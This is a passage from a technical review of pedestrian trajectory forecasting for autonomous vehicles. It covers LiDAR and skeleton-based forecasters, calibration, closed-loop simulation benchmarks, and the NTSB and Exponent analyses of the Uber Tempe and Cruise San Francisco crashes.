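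Comparing two models trained in the same way is fair even if both are weak. But a weak baseline is easier to improve, and that seems to explain part of LiMTR's minADE gains. The retrained baseline's minADE was worse than the published figure by 15 percent for vehicles, 13 percent for cyclists and 7 percent for pedestrians. LiMTR's gains follow the same order, largest for vehicles and smallest for pedestrians. The extra encoder may have recovered some of the accuracy lost in retraining, in which case it would add less to a well-trained MTR.

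This can't explain the mAP gains, because the baseline fell furthest behind on vehicles, where LiMTR brought the smallest improvement. LiMTR's best result is cyclist mAP, at 0.011 above the published MTR. But that score also varies the most, and the retrained baseline had already beaten the published model on it by 0.004 without LiDAR.

### Skeletons inferred from laser points

A skeleton is a stricter test of posture than raw points, because it contains little information besides posture. In their 2023 experiment, Li, Shi and colleagues estimated 3D keypoints from the laser points on each pedestrian and gave the forecaster 20 skeletons covering 2 seconds. The estimator appears to be WS-HPE, whose LiDAR-only version has a mean joint error of 10.8 centimeters. By the same calculation as for newer estimators, an error of that size makes shoulder direction uncertain by about 14 degrees and head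 direction by about 55. Any gain from these skeletons must therefore come almost entirely from the trunk and limbs.

The keypoint encoder treats the 20 skeletons as one graph. Each joint is a node, linked to the joints it shares a bone with and to the same joint in the previous and next frames. Every layer updates a joint's features using the joints linked to it, so after several layers an ankle's features also reflect what the knee and hip were doing a few frames earlier. The network then averages over all joints and frames to get one vector for the person. A separate recurrent network encodes the track, and an attention layer relates the person to the map and to other road users.

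The model outputs the probability that the person is crossing the road at that moment, along with six paths for the next 4 seconds. Like the forecaster TNT, it first proposes endpoints and then draws a path to each.

Li, Shi and colleagues also trained the keypoint encoder on three auxiliary tasks, which are exercises used only during training:

- **A jigsaw puzzle.** They cut the 2 seconds into four pieces, shuffled them, and had the network work out which of the 24 possible orders it had received. They shuffled only the positions of joints relative to the body's center, so the network couldn't solve the puzzle by following the person along the street.
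- **Keypoint prediction.** The network forecasts where each joint will be.
- **Contrastive learning.** The network should produce similar vectors for two shuffled versions of the same person's movement, and different ones for different people.

For the contrastive task, let $z_p$ and $z_q$ be the vectors for two versions of one sequence. The quantity to minimize is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\beta \cos(z_p, z_q))}{\sum_r \exp(\beta \cos(z_p, z_r))}$$

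where the sum runs over the other sequences in the batch and $\beta$ sets how sharply the score distinguishes them. This task rewards the network for ignoring the order of the pieces, while the jigsaw rewards it for noticing the order. The conflict may be harmless, since each task has its own output layers and the contrastive task has a weight of only 0.0001.

The larger of the two datasets was Waymo's own, with 2 million training examples, a detailed map and human labels for crossing. These are the results on 918,000 test examples:

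| Version | Wrong about crossing | minADE, 4 s | minFDE, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keypoints, paths only | | 0.404 m | 0.703 m |
| No keypoints, paths and crossing | 4.1% | 0.418 m | 0.733 m |
| Keypoints, paths only | | 0.397 m | 0.704 m |
| Keypoints, paths and crossing | 3.7% | 0.382 m | 0.682 m |
| The same, with the jigsaw | 2.1% | 0.392 m | 0.685 m |
| The same, with all auxiliary tasks | 2.0% | 0.373 m | 0.638 m |

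Adding keypoints alone changed minFDE by less than a millimeter in the version that forecast only paths. In the version that also learned to recognize crossing, keypoints cut minFDE by 7 percent, but the added task had already made that version's path forecasts worse.

The auxiliary tasks account for 1.7 of the 2.1 percentage points by which the crossing error fell, and for about two thirds of the drop in minFDE from 0.703 to 0.638 meters. This is still evidence that posture helps, though indirect, because the tasks affect the forecast through the keypoint encoder, and the jigsaw can be solved only from how the body moves. It suggests that posture contains useful information that a network doesn't easily find when it is trained only to forecast. The baseline got no comparable extra training, though, so some of the gain may come from better training in general.

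On Waymo's public perception dataset, adding keypoints reduced minFDE from 0.494 meters to 0.451, and adding the auxiliary tasks reduced it further to 0.442, a total improvement of 10.5 percent. The dataset had no crossing labels, so the model forecast only paths.

Keypoints cut minFDE by 9 percent on the public dataset but did not reduce it on the other. The public dataset had no map, so posture may have partly made up for missing information about crosswalks and curbs. It also had only a ninth as many training examples, and a forecaster trained on fewer tracks may gain more from an extra cue. If either explanation is right, keypoints would probably help a robotaxi company less, because it has good maps and plenty of data.

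### A person bending down in the road

Li, Shi and colleagues show a pedestrian standing in the road and bending down to pick something up. The model gave a probability of 0.521 that this person was crossing without keypoints, and 0.203 with them. Without keypoints, the model seems to have relied mostly on whether someone was on the road, and adding them corrected its estimate.

A forecaster like MTR might manage this without a skeleton, because it receives the size of the bounding box, which becomes lower and longer when someone bends down. Li, Shi and colleagues describe the track in their model as positions only, so the skeleton also provided height and heading, which an ordinary box already has. Their comparison may therefore overstate how much a skeleton adds to a full box.

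Their other crossing example is harder to explain that way. A person near the curb stopped waving and began to turn toward the road, and the keypoints raised the crossing probability from 0.288 to 0.608. The box's heading might have shown the turn, but not the waving. In another example, someone had walked up to an intersection and was waiting with both legs straight. The baseline predicted that they would keep walking, while the model with keypoints predicted that they would hardly move. Posture ought to help most in cases like this, because when a person has just stopped, their track still contains a second or more of walking.

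With the skeleton, the car can predict that the person picking something up will stay in place, instead of planning for them to cross. That doesn't make it safe to drive on, because the person is still in the road.

### Skeletons from cameras

Cameras put far more pixels on a person than LiDAR puts points, so a camera skeleton could be a better source of posture. Ghiya, AlShami and Kalita (2025), in *SGNetPose+*, added one to SGNet, a forecaster that predicts where a pedestrian's box will be in the camera image. Their pose estimator found 13 joints per person, from which they also calculated 12 body angles, such as the bend of the knee. They tested both on JAAD and PIE, the two datasets of driving video, up to 1.5 seconds ahead:

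| Change in squared error | JAAD, joints | JAAD, angles | PIE, joints | PIE, angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 0.5 s | −8.5% | +5.3% | −7.3% | −1.2% |
| Average over 1.5 s | −9.7% | +5.4% | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| At 1.5 s | −13.6% | +5.5% | +0.5% | −2.6% |

The 9.7 percent gain in squared error on JAAD is about 5 percent in distance. On PIE, most of the benefit of the joints was gone by 1.5 seconds. Ghiya and colleagues think this is because PIE is larger, so the extra input has less to add. That would match the Waymo results, where keypoints helped more on the smaller dataset.

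Even the gain on JAAD is uncertain. The baseline's error at 1.5 seconds jumped by about 500 points from one training epoch to the next, while adding the skeleton reduced it by only 170. The test set was also small. The pose estimator failed on many low-quality images, which left only 51 of 161 test batches, and Ghiya and colleagues doubled that number by mirroring them. On PIE, 314 of 426 batches were left. The excluded people were presumably the distant, blurred and half-hidden ones, whom a car also has to forecast.

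Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SILM*, report much larger gains, and theirs is the only one of these skeleton forecasters that includes bicycles. It uses nine keypoints for every kind of road user. A pedestrian's are the face, shoulders, hips, knees and ankles. A bicycle or motorcycle has points on its handlebars, seat, pedals or footrests, and wheels, while a car has its center, corners and wheels. SILM combines these with the tracks and forecasts everyone's next 3 seconds without a map. Removing the keypoints gave these results:

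| Dataset | minADE without keypoints | minADE with keypoints | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 0.135 m | 0.092 m | 32% |
| CAIC-TP (Nanjing) | 1.234 m | 0.776 m | 37% |
| nuScenes | 0.218 m | 0.196 m | 10% |

These large gains may not come from posture, because SILM performs suspiciously poorly without keypoints. Its design follows HiVT, an earlier forecaster that doesn't use keypoints and scored 0.102, 0.804 and 0.204 meters in the same tests. The full SILM is only 3 to 10 percent better than HiVT, and on the Nanjing data HiVT had the lower miss rate, 0.08 compared with 0.15. The keypoint module may mostly be making up for something SILM lost when it changed HiVT's design.

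The comparison models also raise doubts. Wayformer's error on Argoverse 2 was 1.01 meters, ten times HiVT's, a far larger gap than one would expect between two established forecasters. Qu and colleagues trained every model with vectors of only 64 numbers to keep the comparison fair, which may have suited some designs much better than others.

SILM also doesn't answer the question about cyclists, because its results aren't split by class. Qu and colleagues report a second error measure that gives slow road users more weight. The keypoints reduced this error by 43 percent on nuScenes, which suggests that pedestrians and cyclists gained most, but by only 13 percent on Argoverse 2, which suggests the opposite. The Nanjing recordings have two frames per second, and people take about two steps per second, so the recordings show a walker's legs only about once per step and the keypoints can show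 little of how the legs move.

### Forecasting the body itself

Han and colleagues' LiDAR-HMP forecasts a person's posture rather than their path. From four sweeps of laser points, spanning 0.4 seconds, it predicts the positions of 24 joints up to 1 second ahead. It first sorts the points into nine body parts and computes features for each part and for the whole body. A set of learned queries, one for each time step, extracts relevant information from these features and converts it into a rough skeleton. Further attention layers then adjust the joints to make them consistent in space and time.

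On LIPD, a dataset of human movement recorded with LiDAR, the average joint error was 6.0 centimeters at 0.1 seconds, 9.4 at 0.4 seconds and 13.5 at 1 second. Han and colleagues compared this with systems that estimate skeletons from the points and then forecast from the skeletons. The best of those had errors of 11.5 centimeters at 0.4 seconds and 14.6 at 1 second. Converting the points to a skeleton seems to lose information, add errors or both. This favors LiMTR's choice of raw points over keypoints, at least for a network that keeps track of body parts.

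The results also suggest roughly how few points are enough. LiDAR-HMP's accuracy was stable out to 17 meters. At about 20 meters, a person returned only around 30 points, enough for a basic outline. By the point-count formula, Waymo's older roof LiDAR gets 30 points from a pedestrian at about 47 meters. If the number of points is what matters, that sensor could capture useful body movement far enough away that a car in the city still has time to brake.

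Han and colleagues imitated partly hidden people by deleting all points inside a randomly placed 40-centimeter cube on the body. When they did this in 80 percent of the frames, the error at 0.4 seconds rose by only 9 percent. A cube that size can remove a whole head or most of a thigh, so the network must be filling in the missing part from the rest of the body and from other frames. Because the cube's position was random, the test doesn't show which parts of the body matter.

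LiDAR-HMP reports no scores for predicting where a person ends up. Han and colleagues center the points on the body before feeding them to the network, so the reported errors probably reflect posture more than location. A good forecast of the next footstep should help predict whether someone steps off a curb, but how much it helps won't be known until it is tested in a forecaster.

### Masking the head or the legs

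None of these experiments removes one part of the body and measures how the predicted path changes. Mu and colleagues came closest when they removed all road-user tokens from MoST on Waymo's data. This reduced accuracy only a little, but the tokens mixed people with vehicles and contained little detail about either.

The masking experiment would be fairly simple to run. Waymo's motion dataset has the points, and Oerlemans and colleagues have released LiMTR's code. The same network could be trained on several versions of the input:

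| Points given to the encoder | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| Everything except the head | The head was supplying it |
| Everything except the legs | Stride and stance were supplying it |
| Another person's points, from a similar distance | The target's own shape was supplying it |
| Points spread evenly over the surface of the box | Something beyond the box was supplying it |

If the gain persists with another person's points, it comes from the added layers or from something as simple as the number of points, not from posture. Each version needs its own training run. Deleting the head only at test time would give the network a kind of input it was never trained on, and some of its errors would come from that mismatch.

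These experiments would have to report results by distance. A gain from posture should shrink as the points thin out, and a gain from the head should disappear by 30 meters. A gain that stays the same from 10 to 60 meters would suggest that the added layers produced it, rather than posture. Separately scoring the moments when people start, stop or turn would also help, because posture adds little while someone keeps walking straight. Vehicles would serve as a check, since their results cannot depend on posture.

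Repeated runs are essential with effects this small. If runs vary with a standard deviation $s$, the number needed per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ is about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $s$ is 0.003, detecting a difference of 0.007 in mAP takes about three runs of each version, or four to five in practice because $s$ is itself uncertain. Detecting a difference of 0.002, like the one between pedestrians and vehicles in LiMTR's results, takes about 35. One full LiMTR run took 80 hours on 12 GPUs, so five runs of each of the four versions would take more than two months on the same machines. With a tenth of the data and half the epochs, as in the smaller LiMTR experiments, those 20 runs would take three or four days.

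This would show little about gaze, which the points don't capture. To use gaze, a forecaster would need camera images of people's faces, and Waymo's motion dataset provides only embeddings. Testing cyclists would require a different mask, one that separates the rider from the bicycle, and more runs than testing pedestrians, because cyclists' scores vary more.

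## How a forecast error becomes a collision, by calculation and simulation

The LiDAR experiments measure forecasts in centimeters, but whether a car hits someone depends on when it starts to brake. Suppose the woman steps off the curb ahead of a car traveling at 25 mph (11.2 meters per second). The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the system recognizes that she is crossing, and the car then slows at 6 meters per second squared. With speed $v$, delay $\tau$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

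$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 3.4 + 10.5 \approx 14 \text{ meters}$$

If the car is a distance $D$ away when she steps off, and the system recognizes the crossing $\delta$ seconds later, a car that has begun to brake but can't stop in time hits her at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,\big(D - v(\tau + \delta)\big)}$$

The table assumes that the car's path begins a meter from the curb, so that she is in its way after 0.8 seconds.

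| Car's distance when she steps off | Recognized 0.5 s before | Recognized as she steps off | Recognized 0.5 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | stops 11.8 m short | stops 6.2 m short | stops 0.6 m short |
| 14 m | stops 5.8 m short | stops 0.2 m short | hits her at 18 mph |
| 10 m | stops 1.8 m short | hits her at 15 mph | hits her at 24 mph |

At 14 meters, a half-second delay means the car hits the pedestrian at 18 mph instead of stopping. The impact speed is high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few meters. At 10 meters, the car can stop only if it predicts the crossing before she leaves the curb, and her posture might help it do that. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark for pedestrian encounters in the CARLA driving simulator, uses a formula that puts the risk of serious injury at about 30 percent for an impact at 18 mph and 51 percent at 25 mph. The formula is rough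 at low speeds, giving a 4 percent risk even at zero.

In half a second she walks about 0.6 meters, close to Wayformer's average pedestrian error of 0.54 meters. If the forecast lagged behind her by that much, the car could lose nearly half a second. In the LiMTR experiment, laser points improved pedestrian minADE by 0.8 centimeters, which she walks in 6 milliseconds. A gain that small would almost never prevent a collision if it were spread evenly over all forecasts, but it could be concentrated in a few cases, as the gain from gaze in virtual reality was.

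### Missed and false crossings

A car can hit a pedestrian whose crossing it failed to forecast. It can also be hit from behind if it brakes for someone it expected to cross who stays on the sidewalk. A driver following 11.2 meters back at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes equally hard, would hit the stopped car at about 18 mph.

Gentler braking largely avoids this. At 2 meters per second squared, the same driver has time to react. But the car needs about 35 meters to stop, so it has to predict the crossing about 3 seconds ahead. A good forecast can therefore make the car's response safer even when emergency braking would also have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

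How likely a crossing must be before the car brakes depends on the cost of each error. If a missed crossing costs $C_m$ and needless braking costs $C_f$, braking is worthwhile when the probability of crossing $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as unnecessary braking, the threshold is 4.8 percent, and a path with a probability of 5 percent justifies braking. But the car would brake unnecessarily for 19 out of 20 such pedestrians. A planner can compromise by slowing down, since at 18 mph the car needs less than 8 meters to stop.

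*HABIT* measures excessive caution with a false positive braking rate, the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crosses. A low rate is not necessarily good, because a car that brakes only once someone is in the road would also have one.

### What average scores hide

Suppose 100 people stand at a curb and five of them cross. A forecaster predicts two paths for each person, one staying at the curb with 95 percent probability and one crossing with 5 percent. Its minADE is nearly perfect because one of the two paths is always right. But a planner that uses only the most probable path will drive toward all five people who cross.

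A second forecaster never predicts a crossing. If the five people who cross each walk 10 meters in 8 seconds, its average error for them is 5 meters, but that adds only 0.25 meters to the average over all 100 people. Another model with the same flaw could offset those 0.25 meters with slightly better forecasts for people who walk straight ahead.

Counting large errors separately makes such failures easier to find. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) reports how often forecasts miss by more than 1 meter, and by how much. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that forecast errors fell roughly into a low-error group and a high-error group. The high-error group made up 6 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. But a large error isn't always dangerous, since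 the person may be walking away from the road.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 5 percent happen 5 percent of the time. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 pedestrians a 5 percent chance of crossing, and the planner brakes only above 10 percent. If 50 of them cross, the forecaster is calibrated, and the planner was set to accept that risk. If 150 cross, the true risk was 15 percent, which is above the braking threshold, but the planner did not brake because the forecast was too low.

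*CoSel* (2026), which describes a driving system that can use detections from roadside sensors and plans shared by other vehicles, provides a measured example. The test sent 15 hypothetical constant-speed paths through each of 5,962 frames and checked which would have hit another road user:

| Predicted risk | Observed frequency of contact |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% with the car's own detections, 2.9% with roadside sensors added |
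| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

The last three rows are for the version with roadside sensors. The system overestimated moderate risks, which would cause needless braking, and missed some risks completely. Adding roadside sensors and shared plans cut the contact rate on "zero-risk" paths from 7.1 to 2.4 percent, but the average calibration error rose slightly, from 0.074 to 0.079. An average calibration score, like minADE, can therefore hide dangerous cases.

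*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) notes that overconfident predictions lead a planner to break its safety limits, while underconfident ones can leave a robot frozen in place. But too much uncertainty can also make a planner less cautious. Suppose the forecast of a person's position is centered on a car's 2-meter-wide path. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 meter, the chance that the person is in the path is 68 percent. If the standard deviation is 5 meters, the chance is only 16 percent. A planner with a limit of 20 percent would brake in the first case and drive on in the second, even though the person's position is less certain.

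According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, few researchers have studied calibration in motion forecasting, and current systems often underestimate uncertainty in unfamiliar or interactive situations. A person about to step off a curb can create such a situation.

### Simulations in which the car acts on its forecasts

On the road, a forecast changes what the car does, which changes what other people do. A benchmark doesn't capture this effect because the car's behavior is fixed in the recording. If the car predicts that a pedestrian will cross, it slows, and she may then cross in front of it. If it predicts that she will wait, it keeps going, and she probably waits.

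Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much this matters by connecting eight forecasters to two planners in a simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They ran 50 scenarios for each forecaster. Their driving score combined speed, smoothness and safety, and they measured safety by how often the car came within a meter of another road user.

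Average error on recorded data had no significant relationship with the driving score. minADE was a somewhat better predictor but still unreliable, and with the more sophisticated planner, lower minADE went with worse driving. When Tran and colleagues instead measured forecast error during the simulated drives, it correlated strongly with driving quality for both planners. They attribute 70 to 77 percent of the mismatch to recorded road users being unable to respond to the car. That share overlaps with other causes, because scoring only the best of several forecasts also removed much of the mismatch.

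The time a forecast took to compute also affected the driving score. When the simulator ran in real time, a constant-velocity forecast that took 1 millisecond led to a score of 0.753, compared with 0.616 for HiVT, a neural network that took 24 milliseconds. With about 30 times as long to compute, the scores were 0.761 and 0.753. Faster hardware should reduce the disadvantage of slower forecasters, but a real car also has to forecast and plan within a fixed time.

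*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) used 50 recorded scenes in which the car had to interact with others, including pedestrian crossings. One planner used only the most probable predicted path. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several paths and delayed committing to one. MTR-Mini and the other "mini" models are smaller versions of the same networks, and the perfect forecaster replays what happened.

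| Forecaster | minADE in simulation | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 6 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 | 3 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 5 | 2 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 | 4 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 8 | 1 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 7 | 4 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 7 | 2 | 0.805 |
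| Simple physics | 1.52–2.93 m | 9 | 2 | 0.748 |

minADE was a poor guide to collisions. Across the six neural networks, its correlation with the number of collisions was about 0.4 for the single-path planner and almost zero for the contingency planner. With so few collisions, though, this experiment could easily miss a real relationship. minADE tracked the overall driving score better, with correlations of about −0.8 and −0.7, but mainly because the two Autobot models were worst on both. Among the other four networks, lower error did not go with better driving.

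The planner made a larger difference than the forecaster. Over all eight forecasters, the single-path planner had 55 collisions and the contingency planner had 19. Even perfect forecasts didn't prevent six collisions with the single-path planner. (The other road users followed their recordings and couldn't react to the car.)

Autobot's forecasts also changed more from one moment to the next, which Bouzidi and colleagues think made the single-path planner repeatedly change its plan. Tran's team had found only a weak link between such changes in forecasts and driving quality, so how much they matter may depend on the planner.

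Results for planners' own paths are similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems on recorded data and in simulation. The overall scores from the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.90, but the collision score on recorded data had a correlation of only 0.45 with simulated driving. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts the car's own path at a busy intersection. When the model replanned every half second instead of once in 6 seconds, its collision rate rose from 1.4 to 14 percent. One likely reason is that small errors take the car into positions that the recordings don't contain. With training in a simulation that responded to the model's actions, the collision rate with half-second replanning was 5.8 percent.

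None of these comparisons tested a planner using the same forecaster both with and without point-cloud input, or counted collisions separately for each type of road user, so they can't show whether the small gains from LiDAR would prevent any collisions with pedestrians.

### Crossing tests in reconstructed streets

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving systems with simulated pedestrians and cyclists. Its simulator turns recorded drives into 3D scenes and generates new camera images and laser points as the car leaves its original path. They placed a pedestrian or rider in the car's lane when the car was between 0.5 and 6 seconds from the crossing point. Three of the systems had collisions only at the two shortest times. The fourth, VAD, hit half of the pedestrians and riders who entered when it was 2 seconds away, and some who entered when it was up to 4 seconds away.

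In the stopping example, the car needs a margin of 1.2 seconds, so collisions at the shortest margins may have been unavoidable. A car at city speed should be able to stop for most people who enter its path 2 seconds ahead. The test used only one to four scenes per system, so the collision rates are imprecise. It also evaluated complete driving systems, so a collision could result from an error in detection, forecasting or planning.

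Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared traffic that replays a recording with traffic that reacts to the car. In 656 paired runs, collisions that weren't the car's fault fell from 195 to 9 when traffic could react, while at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. In nearly all the collisions that disappeared, a replayed vehicle had hit the car from behind. Replay therefore greatly exaggerates the danger of slowing down. Reactive traffic may understate that danger, because the simulated drivers follow a formula and never get distracted.

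### Near misses as a substitute for collisions

Because collisions are rare, traffic engineers also count near misses, using what they call surrogate safety measures. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current motion. For one vehicle following another, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car traveling at 11.2 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle 14 meters away has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.25 seconds. TTC gives no warning about someone standing at the curb, because the car wouldn't hit them if they stayed there.

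Post-encroachment time (PET) is better suited to crossings. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

If the woman leaves the car's path 2.4 seconds after stepping off and the car arrives there at 3 seconds, the PET is 0.6 seconds. A system can measure an ordinary PET only after the car arrives, but it can calculate a predicted PET beforehand from forecasts.

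Bang, Abubakr and colleagues (2026), in *PRISA*, used two roadside LiDARs to predict conflicts at an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Their system forecasts 2.4 seconds ahead and flags a conflict when time-to-collision (TTC) or predicted post-encroachment time (PET) falls below 1.5 seconds. It uses TTC for vehicles following one another, and predicted PET for crossing vehicles and for any encounter involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

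In 10 minutes it flagged 257 pairs of vehicles by TTC and 783 by predicted PET, but only six pairs of a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. Many of these were probably false alarms, because an intersection with more than a thousand real near misses in 10 minutes would be extraordinarily dangerous. Bang and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to the forecaster, which initially predicted that turning or slowing vehicles would go straight. They attribute the low number of pairs involving pedestrians and cyclists to separate signal phases.

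Raising the threshold for predicted PET from 0.5 to 2.4 seconds increased the number of conflicts across all frames only from 1,125 to 1,152. Most predicted values were therefore very low, partly because the system assigns a PET of zero when neither road user clears the conflict area before the forecast ends.

Forecast errors can also distort the measure for pedestrians. The average error 2.4 seconds ahead was 0.93 meters across all road users. If a pedestrian's forecast is off by that much along her path, her arrival time is off by about 0.7 seconds, nearly half the threshold. Processing takes 0.19 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 2 meters. The experiment shows that the system can run in real time, but it didn't check the flagged conflicts against crashes or human judgments, so it doesn't show whether the system finds the dangerous encounters.

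### What simulated pedestrians leave out

Simulated collisions are realistic only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, point out that most pedestrian models reproduce only a few of the things people do when they cross. In many models, the pedestrian decides only once whether to go or wait, so it doesn't step out and then retreat, or accept a smaller gap after a long wait.

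Their own model learns to cross the road in the CARLA simulator by trial and error. It estimates vehicle distances imperfectly, reacts only after a delay, and chooses between stopping, walking, running and stepping back. It reproduced ten documented behaviors, including hesitation, impatience and retreat, though it mostly matched general trends rather than measured rates. Vehicles hit it in 7.5 percent of runs, compared with 23.3 percent for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Both rates are far above those for real pedestrians, so a car's collision rate in such a simulator is weak evidence of its crash rate on the road.

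The model doesn't cover jaywalking, obedience to traffic signals, groups of pedestrians or negotiation with drivers. It also has no realistic gaze behavior, so researchers can't use it to test whether gaze information improves forecasts.

AETHER's pedestrians do turn their heads and bodies. Those stopped at the curb look at the approaching vehicle for 0.4 to 1.2 seconds before they step off. But the programmers chose that rule, and a forecaster could learn it whether or not real people behave that way. The rendered images are also harder to interpret than real ones. UniAD, one of the driving systems tested, had an average precision of 0.345 for detecting pedestrians in real images and 0.137 in AETHER's.

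Rare risky behavior is especially hard to model. AETHER uses recorded crossings from nuScenes to model when its pedestrians step out on their own. None of the 92 recorded moments with a gap below 2 seconds led to a crossing, so its pedestrians never accept such a gap unless the vehicle yields. With only 92 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and pedestrians who accept such gaps are the ones a car is most likely to hit. The crossing tests avoid this problem by setting the timing directly. The recordings contained too few cyclist decisions to fit a model, so the researchers chose the values themselves.

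## Crash investigations and fleet statistics

Unlike simulations, real crashes show how self-driving cars respond to people whose behavior nobody chose in advance. For a few serious crashes, investigators have published enough of the car's internal records to trace the failure to detection, tracking, forecasting or planning. Waymo's fleet statistics cover far more driving, but they measure only the combined result of all these stages.

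### The lost track history in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Street lamps lit the road, and the car had a roof LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the car's internal records. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

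| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
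| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car first detected Herzberg early enough, from more than 100 meters away, but problems with classification kept it from predicting her path correctly. The forecaster predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle, that goal was to follow its lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the forecaster treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions, so it could not determine which way she was moving.

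A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough to avoid the crash. The car was then about 48 meters away and could have stopped in about 42 meters under the system's own limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

Posture would have added little here, because if the system had kept Herzberg's past positions, extending them in a straight line would have put her in the car's lane. Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough. Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB as finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." According to the final report, however, this was not quite absolute. The system assigned no goal to people away from a crosswalk, but it could predict from their velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

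The planning system also failed. When the system identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 meters per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after the system identified the danger, would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph.

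The NTSB determined that the probable cause was a failure by the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been streaming a television show on her phone. It also found that Uber's safety culture contributed. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact.

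### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed the lane of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

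In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from a redacted report by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. At first, the car correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear its lane before it arrived, but it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow for someone in a crosswalk, and that accelerating because of a confident forecast leaves less time to react to a surprise.

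The surprise was also partly predictable. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and 4.8 seconds before the self-driving car did, the car's forecasts of their paths were already consistent with a collision between them. The system didn't account for that possibility. A benchmark that scores each road user's path separately would not have revealed this flaw, because both forecasts could have been accurate.

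The system then lost track of the pedestrian about a second after the Nissan hit her, and afterward recognized her only intermittently. She entered the self-driving car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent concluded that braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

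In its public summary, Cruise nevertheless wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". According to Koopman, Exponent judged that a human driver could not have reacted fast enough, a lower standard than the one it had applied to the car's own abilities. A companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel doesn't settle the disagreement, because the copy that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator covers the company's dealings with officials and leaves the safety of its cars to engineers.

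The dragging had a separate cause. The system misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. LiDAR was little help at this point because the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from the sensors. A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified them.

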